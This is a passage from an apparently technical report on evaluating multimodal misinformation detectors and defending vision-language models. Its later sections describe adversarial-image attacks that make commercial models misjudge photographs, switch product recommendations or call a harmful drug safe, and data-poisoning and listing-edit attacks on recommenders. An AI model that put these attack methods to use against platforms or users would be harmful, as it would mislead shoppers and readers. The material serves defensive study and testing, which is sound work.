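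A platform can also check every post with a detector that uses little compute, then check the flagged posts with one that uses more. If MERIT checked the 57,500 flags and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, about 25% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, both may misclassify the same stock photographs, so the gain would probably be smaller.

Showing readers a correction is less drastic than removing the post. Jaidka and colleagues, who include SNIFFER's developers, tested this on about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Some participants got links to fact-checks, some a written explanation, and some a chatbot that took them through SNIFFER's checks. All three slightly reduced people's willingness to share false claims, by about 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot was best at helping people tell true posts from false ones, but the effect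 was only about 0.10 standard deviations and was gone a week later, so a platform can't expect one explanation to protect people from later misleading posts.

### What platforms have disclosed

The best-documented systems on platforms look for copies of pictures that people have already checked. In May 2020, Facebook said that its SimSearchNet system compared every picture uploaded to Facebook and Instagram with databases that people had compiled, including one for COVID-19 misinformation. The company said it had put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content that April, based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles. In 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, ended its US fact-checking programme and turned to notes written by users.

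X, then called Twitter, began using such notes for pictures in May 2023. When users write a note about a picture, the platform can show the note on other posts with a matching picture. X also publishes the notes, and Skoularikis and colleagues used them to find examples of misinformation for their dataset.

Matching copies avoids much of the base-rate problem because a person has already judged the picture. But it cannot catch the first misleading use of a photograph, and it can put a warning on a post that uses the same photograph correctly. If a fact-checker has debunked the City A post, a system that compares only pictures would also flag a truthful post about Mabi.

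Neither announcement gave an error rate or described a test of whether a new picture fits its caption. The COSMOS, SNIFFER and MERIT papers report results on research datasets, not on a platform's live posts.

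## Checking whether a misinformation detector works on new content

A detector's published accuracy depends on the test posts as well as on the detector. To judge it, a reader needs to know where the false posts came from, how accurate a detector could be without relying on their meaning, and how much accuracy drops on posts from other sources.

### The score to beat

The easiest check is to compare the detector's score with that of a program that gives every post the same answer. In MMFakeBench, the collection that Shopnil and colleagues used to test MERIT, 70% of the posts are misinformation. A program that labels every post as misinformation therefore has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. Its F1 for misinformation is 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 82.4%, slightly higher than MERIT's 81.65%.

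Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of false posts the detector catches and the share of genuine posts it passes. The program that calls everything false scores 50%, and MERIT scores 72.4%. Shopnil and colleagues also ran an earlier system, MMD-Agent, on the same language model. MERIT's F1 was 2.85 points higher, but MMD-Agent's balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.2%. MERIT's AUROC was higher (77.7% against 72.3%), so it may still be the better system at a different cut-off.

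Developers can also inflate a detector's accuracy by tuning it on the test posts. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, read the code behind several papers on VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets with pictures, and concluded that the developers had done this. The researchers' own picture-only model had an accuracy of 83.7% when tuned on the test posts and 81.0% when tuned on separate posts.

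### Where the test posts come from

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, assembled 11,000 picture-text pairs from older collections and AI tools:

- 3,300 pairs have false text. Some of it comes from fact-checking sites, some consists of altered Wikipedia sentences, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The pictures are AI-generated or closely matching news photographs.
- 1,100 pairs have true text and an altered or generated picture.
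- 3,300 pairs have a picture and a text that do not fit together, many of them from NewsCLIPpings.
- 3,300 pairs are genuine and come from news sites, Reddit and MSCOCO.

A detector could exploit these origins, because the genuine pairs include no altered Wikipedia sentences or deliberately generated pictures. Recognising either is enough to call a pair false. MERIT applies such a rule, treating a post as misinformation if the model is more than 60% confident that the picture is AI-generated. The rule suits MMFakeBench, but on a platform it would also flag jokes and art like those that Skoularikis and colleagues collected.

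*MiRAGeNews* (Huang, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) started with 6,500 photographs and captions from the New York Times. GPT-4 turned each caption into a misleading one that kept the same names, and the image generator Midjourney made a picture to match. All the false pairs, and none of the genuine ones, are therefore AI-generated. Because the collection has no real photographs with false captions and no generated illustrations with true ones, it tests whether a detector can recognise AI-generated content, not whether it can tell true from false. People recognised only 60% of the generated pictures as AI-generated, but a detector given only the pictures was right 98% of the time.

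*VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) contains 31,339 articles from 58 news outlets, each with its first picture. GPT-4o classified each article three times as either likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and 22 experts reviewed the labels. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But people can agree on a label without checking the facts. Under these labels, 57% of the articles are likely disinformation, a surprisingly high share for a collection that includes the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal. The labels may partly reflect tone or political slant, and a detector could score well by learning to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling patterns.

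VERITE has only 1,000 pairs, but it is the most carefully controlled of the four. Papadopoulos and colleagues built it from 338 fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters. One concerns a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge, taken near Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020. A false caption placed the collapse in the 2022 war in Ukraine. For the out-of-context version, the team paired the true caption with a photograph of a collapsed bridge in Chile. They also removed giveaway words such as "supposedly" and gave the true and false captions the same sentence structure.

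In VERITE, each original photograph appears once with its true caption and once with a false one. Each true caption also appears twice, usually once with the right photograph and once with a wrong one. A detector that uses only the photograph or only the caption will therefore often give the same answer for a true pair and a false one. VERITE's main weakness is that its fact-checks end in January 2023, so newer language models may have been trained on them.

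### Training on one collection and testing on another

In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) measured how well detectors trained on one dataset work on others. They built 225 detectors by combining five image encoders, five text encoders, three kinds of classifier and three ways of fusing picture and text. They froze the encoders and trained only the classifiers. The study took 3,375 experiments: 675 to train each detector on MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews and VLDBench separately, 1,350 to measure the effect of removing the picture or the text, and 1,350 to test each trained detector on the other two datasets.

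The main measure is macro-precision, which averages how often a "false" verdict is right and how often a "genuine" verdict is right. If 80 of 100 flagged posts are false and 30 of 50 passed posts are genuine, macro-precision is (80% + 60%) / 2 = 70%.

When the training and test posts came from the same collection, macro-precision averaged 88.3% on MiRAGeNews, 73.2% on MMFakeBench and 62.8% on VLDBench. Logistic regression, the best classifier on MiRAGeNews, averaged 91.7% there. These tests were fairly easy because Sharma and Patil split each collection at random. In MiRAGeNews, a real caption could be in the training set while its false counterpart, with the same names, was in the test set. The random split also mixed into the training data the BBC and CNN items that Huang and colleagues had reserved for testing.

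The next table shows how detectors performed on posts from a collection they weren't trained on. The loss is relative to detectors trained on the same collection as the test posts.

| Training → test | Macro-precision | Loss | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench → MiRAGeNews | 63.3% | 25.1 points | 67.7% | 57.8% |
| MiRAGeNews → MMFakeBench | 62.6% | 10.6 | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| MMFakeBench → VLDBench | 54.5% | 8.3 | 56.6% | 57.4% |
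| VLDBench → MMFakeBench | 52.6% | 20.5 | 54.7% | 48.7% |
| VLDBench → MiRAGeNews | 52.0% | 36.3 | 53.1% | 51.4% |
| MiRAGeNews → VLDBench | 49.3% | 13.6 | 48.9% | 44.9% |

Even detectors trained on VLDBench did poorly on it, so scores there had little room to fall. The 8.3-point loss on VLDBench, the smallest, is therefore not a sign of good transfer.

AUROC shows most clearly how little the detectors had learned that applied elsewhere. It is the probability that a detector scores a random false post above a random genuine one, so guessing gives 50%. The detectors trained on MiRAGeNews got 48.9% on VLDBench, which is no better than guessing, and moving the cut-off would hardly have helped.

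Accuracy can hide this. The 57.4% in the third row is better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but labelling every article in VLDBench disinformation would score 57.1%. The 44.9% in the last row is close to the 42.9% a detector would get by labelling none of them disinformation. A detector that has learned to recognise generated pictures would be expected to flag few articles in VLDBench, which consists of ordinary news articles.

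The labels also mean different things in the three collections. A perfect detector of AI-generated content would do no better than chance on VLDBench if the outlets used only real photographs and human writers, so the low scores do not prove that the detectors failed at the task they were trained for. A buyer therefore cannot assume that "misinformation detector" means the same thing in two papers. The best transfer was between MMFakeBench and MiRAGeNews, probably because both contain AI-generated pictures among their false posts.

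Changing the detector's components affected performance less than changing the collection. Within a collection, the best and worst image encoders differed by 7.5 points on average, the classifiers by 5.3, and the text encoders and fusion methods by about 2 each. SigLIP was the best image encoder. Joining the image and text embeddings before classification gave 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for combining separate image and text scores. On a new collection, the advantage of joining them first shrank to 0.7 points, and SigLIP was no longer clearly better than CLIP.

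Sharma and Patil give narrow margins of error, mostly below one point for the transfer results. These margins measure variation among their detectors, but three collections are too few to estimate how far the score would fall on a fourth.

### Removing the picture or the text

Sharma and Patil also removed one input at a time from the finished detectors. On average, macro-precision fell by 13.4 points without the picture and by 4.8 points without the text.

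| Collection | Loss without the picture | Loss without the text |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 21.7 points | 6.5 points |
| MMFakeBench | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| VLDBench | 9.0 | 1.4 |

They conclude that using both text and pictures helps mostly because of the pictures. However, they cut every text to 64 tokens, and the articles in VLDBench are at least 20 sentences long. The detectors received only the opening lines of those articles, which may explain why removing the text made so little difference on VLDBench.

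As with recommenders, hiding an input from a trained model measures how much that model depends on it, not how well a model could do with only the other input. In one group of detectors on MiRAGeNews, removing the picture lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 64.6%, but AUROC only from 97.0% to 87.3%. The text still separated most of the false posts from the genuine ones, but the cut-off no longer suited the scores. When Huang and colleagues instead trained a detector on the text alone, it classified 83.2% of their New York Times test pairs correctly.

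Khatiwada found the opposite pattern in NEPOOC-M, the Nepali collection. Text alone scored 94.7%, and text with pictures scored 94.6%. When Khatiwada swapped the pictures between posts or replaced them with black images, at most one of the 228 predictions changed in any run.

The two results are compatible because how a collection is built determines which input reveals the correct label. The next table shows the accuracy of models trained on text, pictures or both. For models trained on both, it gives the better result from the two ways Papadopoulos and colleagues combined the inputs.

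| Collection | Text | Picture | Both | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews, New York Times items | 83.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 50% |
| VMU-Twitter | 74.7% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 57% |
| NEPOOC-M | 94.7% | 50.0% | 94.6% | 50% |
| COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 66.9% | 50% |
| NewsCLIPpings, one version | 50.0% | 53.7% | 84.3% | 50% |
| VERITE, three classes | 43.7% | 34.8% | 52.1% | 34% |

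In MiRAGeNews, every false pair has a generated picture, so a detector can identify false pairs from the picture alone. Many pictures in VMU-Twitter are doctored, and its training set has only 410 pictures for about 16,000 tweets, so a model can memorize the pictures and ignore the text of the tweets.

NEPOOC-M pairs each picture with both a true and a false caption, so a model given only the picture is right exactly half the time. But the captions differ in style. About 98% of the true ones end with a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, compared with 11% of the false ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked 200 examples from COSMOS and found that 41% were false claims with only a loosely related picture, so looking at the picture doesn't help to identify them as false.

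NewsCLIPpings pairs real pictures with real captions, so neither is wrong on its own. VERITE comes close to this using real misinformation, but its captions still contain some clues about which pairs are misleading. When Papadopoulos and colleagues compared only the truthful and miscaptioned pairs, a text-only model reached 64.8%, while the best result with pictures added to the same training data was 64.5%. They therefore advise against splitting the test this way.

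### Evidence that detectors learn shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that happens to go with the right answer in one dataset. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simple classifier on six similarity scores that rivalled much more complex systems on NewsCLIPpings, but it relied on shortcuts. One was how closely a caption resembled text from a web search. On NewsCLIPpings, the median similarity was 0.63 for truthful pairs and 0.32 for mismatched ones, so a close match suggested that a pair was truthful. On VERITE, miscaptioned pairs had higher similarity than truthful ones, so the same clue was misleading.

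A larger model did not solve the problem. The team added the six scores to a transformer that also received the full embeddings of the post and the web evidence. Its accuracy was 93.3% on NewsCLIPpings and 81.0% on VERITE's truthful and out-of-context pairs. Without the six scores, its accuracy on those VERITE pairs fell to 71.0%. Even with them, it caught only 13% of the miscaptioned pairs. A model that checked facts should have caught more, since the web evidence might reveal a wrong date or place.

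Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to find the individual posts that a detector can judge from one input. A claim that Hitler has come back to life, for example, is false whatever the picture shows. One of their three methods gives a model credit for each correct verdict, 1 if it used one input and 2 if it used both, and then divides the credit between picture and text:

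picture's share = ½ × (credit for picture alone + credit for both - credit for text alone)

The formula for the text is the same, but with the values for the picture-only and text-only models swapped. If the picture-only model and the combined model are right but the text-only model is wrong, the picture gets ½ × (1 + 2 - 0) = 1.5 and the text gets ½ × (0 + 2 - 1) = 0.5. The method then classes the post as biased towards the picture.

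However, the method also classifies a post as balanced when the text alone and the picture alone both give the right answer, because each gets a share of 1. A developer who kept only balanced posts would therefore keep many that don't require comparing picture and text.

Of Lin and colleagues' other two methods, one traces which input most influences a language model's answer, and the other estimates the effect of replacing parts of the input. The researchers compared all three methods with human judgments on 300 posts from MMFakeBench and Fakeddit, a large collection from Reddit. Combining the methods by vote was more reliable than using one, but the results changed with the choice of detector. The methods also tended to disagree on biased posts, which developers most need to find. The methods are useful for choosing posts to inspect by hand, but not for certifying that a collection is free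 of shortcuts.

### Whether stronger systems transfer better

Sharma and Patil acknowledge that there are stronger detectors than frozen encoders with small classifiers. A model that fine-tunes its encoders, compares words with parts of the picture, or looks up evidence might learn something more general.

Huang and colleagues provide the fairest test of whether a detector works on new content, because they kept the task the same while changing the publisher and image generator. They trained detectors on New York Times items and Midjourney pictures, then tested them on BBC and CNN items and pictures from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. The detectors included HAMMER, an existing model that checks for inconsistencies between picture and text, which they fine-tuned for the test. They also tested their own detector, MiRAGe, which keeps its main encoders frozen and also examines individual objects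 in the picture.

| Detector | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | Genuine pairs flagged, new sources | False pairs caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMMER, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 82.3% | 6.2% | 70.8% |
| MiRAGe | 98.4% | 83.7% | 23.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 51.8% | 79.1% | 0% | 58.0% |

HAMMER and MiRAGe lost 15 to 17 points, much less than the 36 points in Sharma and Patil's worst case. The two had similar overall accuracy on new sources but made different mistakes. MiRAGe wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine New York Times pairs, 19.2% of those from the BBC and 28.0% of those from CNN. It had probably learned in part what New York Times items look like. A platform using MiRAGe would wrongly flag many ordinary news posts, while one using HAMMER would miss more generated ones.

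GPT-4o caught at least 80% of the pairs with DALL-E 3 pictures but only 3.6% of those with Midjourney pictures. It is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better, but they need the same test with image generators they have not encountered.

Looking up evidence helps detectors, but they can still be less accurate on new content. RED-DOT, a system that selects relevant web evidence, scored 90.3% on NewsCLIPpings and 76.9% on VERITE's truthful and out-of-context pairs. MERIT was equally accurate on two sets of posts, but both came from MMFakeBench, so this did not test whether it works on a different dataset.

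Training on artificial examples can cause a similar drop. Skoularikis and colleagues trained models to sort AI-generated pictures into jokes, art and misinformation. The models reached 96.6% on artificial validation examples kept out of training, but the best scored 71.6% on real posts from X and Reddit. Better artificial examples can help a little. Papadopoulos and colleagues paired news photographs with misleading captions that people had written on Reddit. Adding these pairs to the training data raised three-class accuracy on VERITE from 47.7% to 52.1%.

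On this evidence, a strong detector can keep most of its accuracy on new sources if the kind of falsehood stays the same, but none of these systems has been shown to do so when the kind of falsehood changes too.

### A test before deployment

A platform or a buyer can find most of these problems with four steps.

1. **Split by date and source.** Train on posts up to a certain date, and test on later posts from publishers and accounts that are not in the training data. Keep all posts about one event, and all copies of one picture, on the same side of the split. If the system contains a language model, use test posts newer than that model's training data. If it searches the web, block pages published after the post, because otherwise it may simply find the fact-check.

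2. **Remove each input in turn.** Train one detector on the text alone and another on the pictures alone, and compare both with the full system. Add a simple classifier that sees only caption length and punctuation. Then swap the pictures between test posts. If the verdicts hardly change, the detector is ignoring the pictures. This step is necessary even with a split by source. When Khatiwada held out whole publishers, a classifier based on punctuation and script still scored 96% to 99%, because the publishers shared the same habits.

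3. **Test on real fact-checked posts.** Report separate results for out-of-context images, miscaptioned images, and altered or generated pictures, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Include ordinary genuine posts too. Fact-checkers choose conspicuous claims, so their articles are a poor guide to how often a detector will flag a holiday photograph or a local news report.

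4. **Report false alarms by topic and language.** Suppose a detector wrongly flags 27 of 900 genuine English posts and 30 of 100 genuine Nepali ones. The overall rate is 5.7%, but it is 3% in English and 30% in Nepali. Each group needs enough posts to measure this. With 300 genuine posts and a false alarm rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Khatiwada's test set had 180 Nepali captions but only 34 in English and 14 that mixed the two languages, too few for firm conclusions about either smaller group.

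## Guarding against images altered to fool the model

The tests described so far used pictures that nobody had altered to mislead the model. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a model represents it as something other than what people see. For example, a shopper still sees a kettle, but the encoder computes an embedding close to that of a camera. Writing in a picture can cause similar errors, as the iPod label on the apple did, but it is easier to notice than these slight alterations.

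### How a small change moves an embedding

An encoder computes an embedding from every pixel, so many tiny changes can add up. Suppose it computes one number in the embedding by adding half of a picture's 150,000 pixel values and subtracting the other half. Random noise that moves every value up or down by one mostly cancels out, typically changing the result by about 400. If each value instead moves in whichever direction increases the result, the result changes by 150,000, although both pictures look almost the same to a person. Real encoders are more complicated, but the same principle explains why random noise in a photograph rarely causes the errors that deliberate changes can.

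The effect often carries over to models the attacker has never seen. Encoders learn from similar pictures and captions, so they rely on similar visual cues. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) prepared their images using only public CLIP models, then tested them on commercial models whose design they did not know. They suspect the alterations work on other models because they contain faint features of the other subject, which many models recognise.

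A model fooled in this way gives an answer that would be reasonable for a different picture. Training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because nothing in the request looks harmful.

### Tests on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of eight well-documented events, including the first moon landing and Japan's surrender in 1945. They asked six models whether each photograph was authentic, five times per photograph, for a total of 40 trials per model.

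| Model | Trials in which it judged the photograph fake |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |

For seven of the eight photographs, every model was wrong at least once in five trials, so even the lowest error rate offers little protection if someone can ask again. The table has no rates for the unaltered photographs, so some of the errors might have occurred without the alterations, though probably few with pictures this famous. Eight photographs are too few to rank the models precisely.

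The shopping test compared a $50 watch with a $440 Casio G-Shock. All six models, which in this test included Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended the Casio at first but switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its photograph. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, also recommended a product with an altered image in a screenshot of Amazon search results, calling it "more premium" than its competitors.

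The same method can harm a competitor. All six models recommended an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung watch, but most changed their recommendation when the Apple Watch's photograph was altered. A rival would need to change another seller's photograph, which marketplaces normally prevent. Each of these shopping results comes from a single set of products, so the results show that the attack can work but not how often it would.

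Stopping a model from recognising what a picture shows is easier than making it identify the picture as something specific. In a test on 90 altered photographs of public figures, the four models that would name people failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the researchers intended in only 22% to 54%.

Reverse image search had the same weakness. For one altered photograph of a public figure, Google returned results about someone else. For another, Google, Yandex and Bing all returned only generic results. A misinformation detector that relies on finding the original photograph could therefore fail at that step too.

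### Where the attack weakens

Altered pictures can show visible patterns, especially at high resolution. When Zhang and colleagues put an original portrait beside its altered copy, three of the models identified them as two different people. But when they asked which portrait was manipulated, the models picked the right one from its visible noise.

Clear text in the picture also weakens the effect. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. When they altered the whole screenshot, it worked on several, but asking about what the article said still produced the right name.

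Text does not protect models completely. With a stronger, more visible alteration to a photograph of a medicine box, five of the six models answered that a drug known to cause birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a warning.

A detailed answer can show users that the model's description doesn't match the image. When Grok recommended worn-out, unbranded shoes from an altered photograph, it called them Air Jordans, an error that an attentive customer could notice. An assistant that gives only one-sentence answers is harder to check because it may leave out such details.

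Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no response when they published in May.

### Newer models

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) tests GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 pictures that were altered without querying these models. The attack succeeded in 93% of cases for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini and 64% for Claude.

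The definition of success was lenient, since the model's description only had to be somewhat similar to the intended one. The descriptions contained all three expected keywords in only 19%, 16% and 10% of cases. The altered images usually moved the description towards another subject without fully replacing the real one.

The result for Claude also shows the danger of testing a model against a single attack. Two earlier methods had succeeded on the same model in only 9% and 20% of cases, while the new method succeeded in 64%. Letting Claude reason at length before answering lowered that rate only to 60%.

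Some evidence suggests that newer models are harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small OpenAI models by asking whether an altered picture and text matched, as a mismatch detector would. One established attack fooled the two GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 47% and GPT-5 Nano 33%. There seems to be no published test of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so it is unclear how vulnerable they are.

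### Edited listings and poisoned data

A dishonest seller can also target a recommender by changing either the item it ranks or the data it learns from. A group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studied both. *C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers a seller who controls one listing's text and picture but has no access to the recommender and cannot test the changes on it. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data.

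| | C3H | VENOMREC |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Text and picture of one listing | 0.1% of user accounts, including their histories, reviews and pictures |
| When the attack happens | After training | Before training |
| Users with the item in their top 20, before | 0% | 0% |
| Users with the item in their top 20, after | 27% for short videos, 3% to 6% for beauty products | 58% to 88% for three types of product, 73% on average |
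| Effect of three defences | Changed the result by less than 0.4 points | Still at least 64% for clothing |

The 27% figure overstates C3H's power. It is an average over nine videos that the recommender had not placed in any test user's top 20. Fifteen other attacks on the same videos, many much cruder, reached 15% to 20%, so almost any change seems to have moved these videos up, and C3H's advantage was about 8 points. The test also started with the item already among the recommender's candidates, so it doesn't show whether an obscure listing would get that far. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the attack works on a live platform.

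C3H's edits resemble those an honest seller would make, such as a shorter title or a closer crop, so filters that look for unusual content hardly affected it. This resemblance also makes the boundary between an attack and good marketing unclear.

VENOMREC had a much larger effect, but the attacker needs more control. The attacker doesn't know the recommender's parameters but does know which public encoders it uses. In the clothing data, 0.1% of users is about 39 accounts. On a platform with 100 million users, the same share would be 100,000 accounts, which would be harder to create unnoticed.

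Adding the clothing item to fake shopping histories was enough to put it in the top 20 for 27% of users. Coordinated changes to the text and pictures raised this to 72%. Guan and colleagues describe the method as adjusting the features an encoder computes from a picture. A real account can only upload a picture, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

In both studies, recommendations of other items stayed about as accurate as before, so a platform that monitors only overall accuracy would probably miss either attack.

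Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AUV-Fusion* that for a seller, altering a photograph of their own product is cheaper than running fake accounts and harder to detect. For their attack, they assume that the seller knows some customers' shopping histories but nothing about the recommender's design.

### Cases outside research

None of these papers documents a real seller or propagandist using such an image. Zhang and colleagues mention attacks outside research only as a future possibility.

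Tests of shopping agents often give the attacker favourable conditions. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes a test shop that shows five suitable products without prices, so the agent has little besides the pictures to base its choice on. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a merchant tries to make an agent buy a product that doesn't meet the customer's criteria. The researchers assume the merchant knows the layout of the page the agent will see, and they call their setup a controlled benchmark, not a claim about live shops.

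The lack of cases in these papers is weak evidence that nobody is altering images to fool the model. A seller who benefits has no reason to report it, and a platform that doesn't look for altered images is unlikely to find them. But a dishonest seller has simpler options, such as copying a better product's photograph. Most shops should prepare for adversarial images without treating them as their main fraud problem.

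### Making the model harder to fool

In robust training, the developer adds altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Zhang and colleagues consider this one of the few defences that still work when attackers adapt to them. But it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, becomes harder as models grow, and protects poorly against kinds of alteration that were not in the training data. Other defences have a worse record. In a 2020 review cited by Zhang and colleagues, researchers broke all 13 published defences they examined.

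A shop that buys its model can at least compare how well the options resist attack. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that one attack succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B. A low success rate for one attack may not last, as the Claude results show.

Another approach is to clean each picture before the model processes it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, add noise to the picture and then use an image-generating model to remove the noise, which also removes much of the alteration. They tested this on an agent that chose among five products on 60 altered shop pages.

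| Step before the agent sees the page | Right choices on altered pages | Accuracy lost on ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and removing noise | 85.0% | 3.0 points |
| Heavy compression | 68.3% | 7.5 points |
| Best simple step that costs no more accuracy than the first | 40.0% | 3.0 points or less |

These figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning step, and one who does may succeed much more often. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, compressing the images cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an attack that accounted for compression succeeded 53.3% of the time.

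Cleaning can also destroy useful detail. When Lin and colleagues shrank each picture first, as the original version of their method does, accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell by 36 points. A drop that large would be a serious problem for a shop that needs to read labels.

Converting pictures to greyscale can help detect some that have been altered. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures that score high against many texts at once, in effect deliberate hubs. Their scores dropped sharply in greyscale, and a check based on this classified 91% of pictures correctly. If altered pictures are rare, though, most flags will be false alarms, as with mismatched posts. The result also covers only altered pictures made by the researchers' own method.

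### Checking with a second source

A second model helps only if the same altered picture doesn't fool it too. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that pictures altered using one version of CLIP caused search errors about 84% of the time on another CLIP model, but only 32% to 50% of the time on ALBEF, which has a different design. A shop should therefore choose a second model that differs in design and training, and treat disagreement between the two as a reason for review.

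Buying a model from a different company is not enough to guard against altered images. Zhang and colleagues fooled models from six companies with the same photographs, possibly because the models had learned similar visual cues.

Comparing the picture with its text works best when the attacker has changed only one of them. If the photograph of a cheap watch is altered to have the embedding of a different product, its similarity to its own title may fall. This check would probably miss C3H and VENOMREC, which are designed to keep picture and text consistent. In the VENOMREC experiments on clothing, the coordinated attack put the item in the top 20 for 72% of users, compared with 9% and 13% for two attacks that changed only pictures.

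Comparing a listing's new photograph with its old one provides a separate check. If, for example, the pixels are nearly identical but the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, someone should look at both versions, because an honest edit that small should barely move the embedding. This check cannot help with a new listing, and it would miss edits like C3H's, which don't need to move the embedding far. Guan and colleagues suggest monitoring edits to listings, but they haven't tested it and warn that it may block legitimate changes.

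### Limiting the damage

A platform can look for altered images by reviewing sudden rank gains, which doesn't require it to recognise the alteration. Each day, it can list the items whose exposure has risen most and have a person compare the old and new versions of each listing. To look for poisoned data, it can run the old and retrained recommenders for the same users before launching the retrained one, then inspect the items that gained most.

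None of these studies tested this defence. Sales, holidays and sudden popularity also cause rank gains, so reviewers would see many legitimate listings. An attacker with many products could keep each gain small enough to escape notice. An item that moves from no user's top 20 to most users' top 20 should still be easy to spot.

Giving automated verdicts less authority reduces the harm from an attack, whatever method the attacker uses, though it doesn't prevent the attack. A shopping assistant can take the brand, model and price from the catalogue instead of inferring them from the photograph, and ask the customer to confirm before it buys anything. It can also name the product it sees, so that software can compare this with the title. A platform can send a "fake" verdict to a reviewer instead of publishing it as fact. Zhang and colleagues also suggest labelling such answers as potentially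 misleading and limiting how far they spread. They mention provenance records as a possible longer-term way to establish authenticity.

For most shops, these limits and the review of rank gains are a sensible start. They have less experimental support than cleaning, but they don't depend on predicting how the attacker will alter the picture.

### Attackers who can try again

A defence that stops 95% of attempts may still fail against someone who can retry. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, then

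chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 - 0.95^*n*

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, since a product that is hard to disguise once will probably be hard to disguise again. But attackers can learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test pictures privately, through a developer's interface or a private account, and publish only one that works. The platform then sees only the successful attempt. A buyer should therefore ask how a defence performs when the attacker can make many attempts and knows how the defence works.

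A defence is more useful if failed attempts have consequences. If a marketplace suspends a seller after three rejected pictures, the chance of success within those three attempts is about 14%. The seller could open new accounts, but each one takes time and may attract attention. This protection is weaker if the marketplace uses an unmodified public model, because the attacker can practise on their own copy.

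## Finding copied, counterfeit and fake listings

Dishonest sellers rarely need to alter a photograph to fool a model, because copying one is easier. Help Net Security's *Fake online stores look real, rank high, and trap unsuspecting buyers* describes how fraudsters use website-copying tools to take logos, product photographs and "trust" badges from a brand's site. But a marketplace can trace copied photographs by comparing them with the ones it already stores.

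### Three questions behind one score

A marketplace looks for copies by encoding each new listing and retrieving the most similar stored ones, using the same kind of nearest-neighbour index as product search. It then has to decide whether two listings use the same photograph, whether they show the same product, and whether the product on sale is genuine. Suppose a brand sells a handbag, and five other listings have the following similarities to the brand's own listing.

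| New listing | Similarity | Same photograph | Same product | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised shop, brand's photograph | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfeiter, brand's photograph | 1.00 | Yes | No | No |
| Owner selling a used bag, own photograph | 0.86 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfeiter, own photograph of a good copy | 0.86 | No | No | No |
| Another brand's similar bag | 0.86 | No | No | Yes |

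The first two listings use the same photograph, so even a better encoder could not distinguish them. The good copy scores as high as the used original because the two may differ only in the lining or the quality of the leather, which the photograph doesn't show. No cut-off score separates the genuine bags from the counterfeits, so each question needs its own check.

### The same photograph

A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. One common version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Two copies of one photograph might differ in 3 of these answers, while unrelated photographs differ in about 32 on average.

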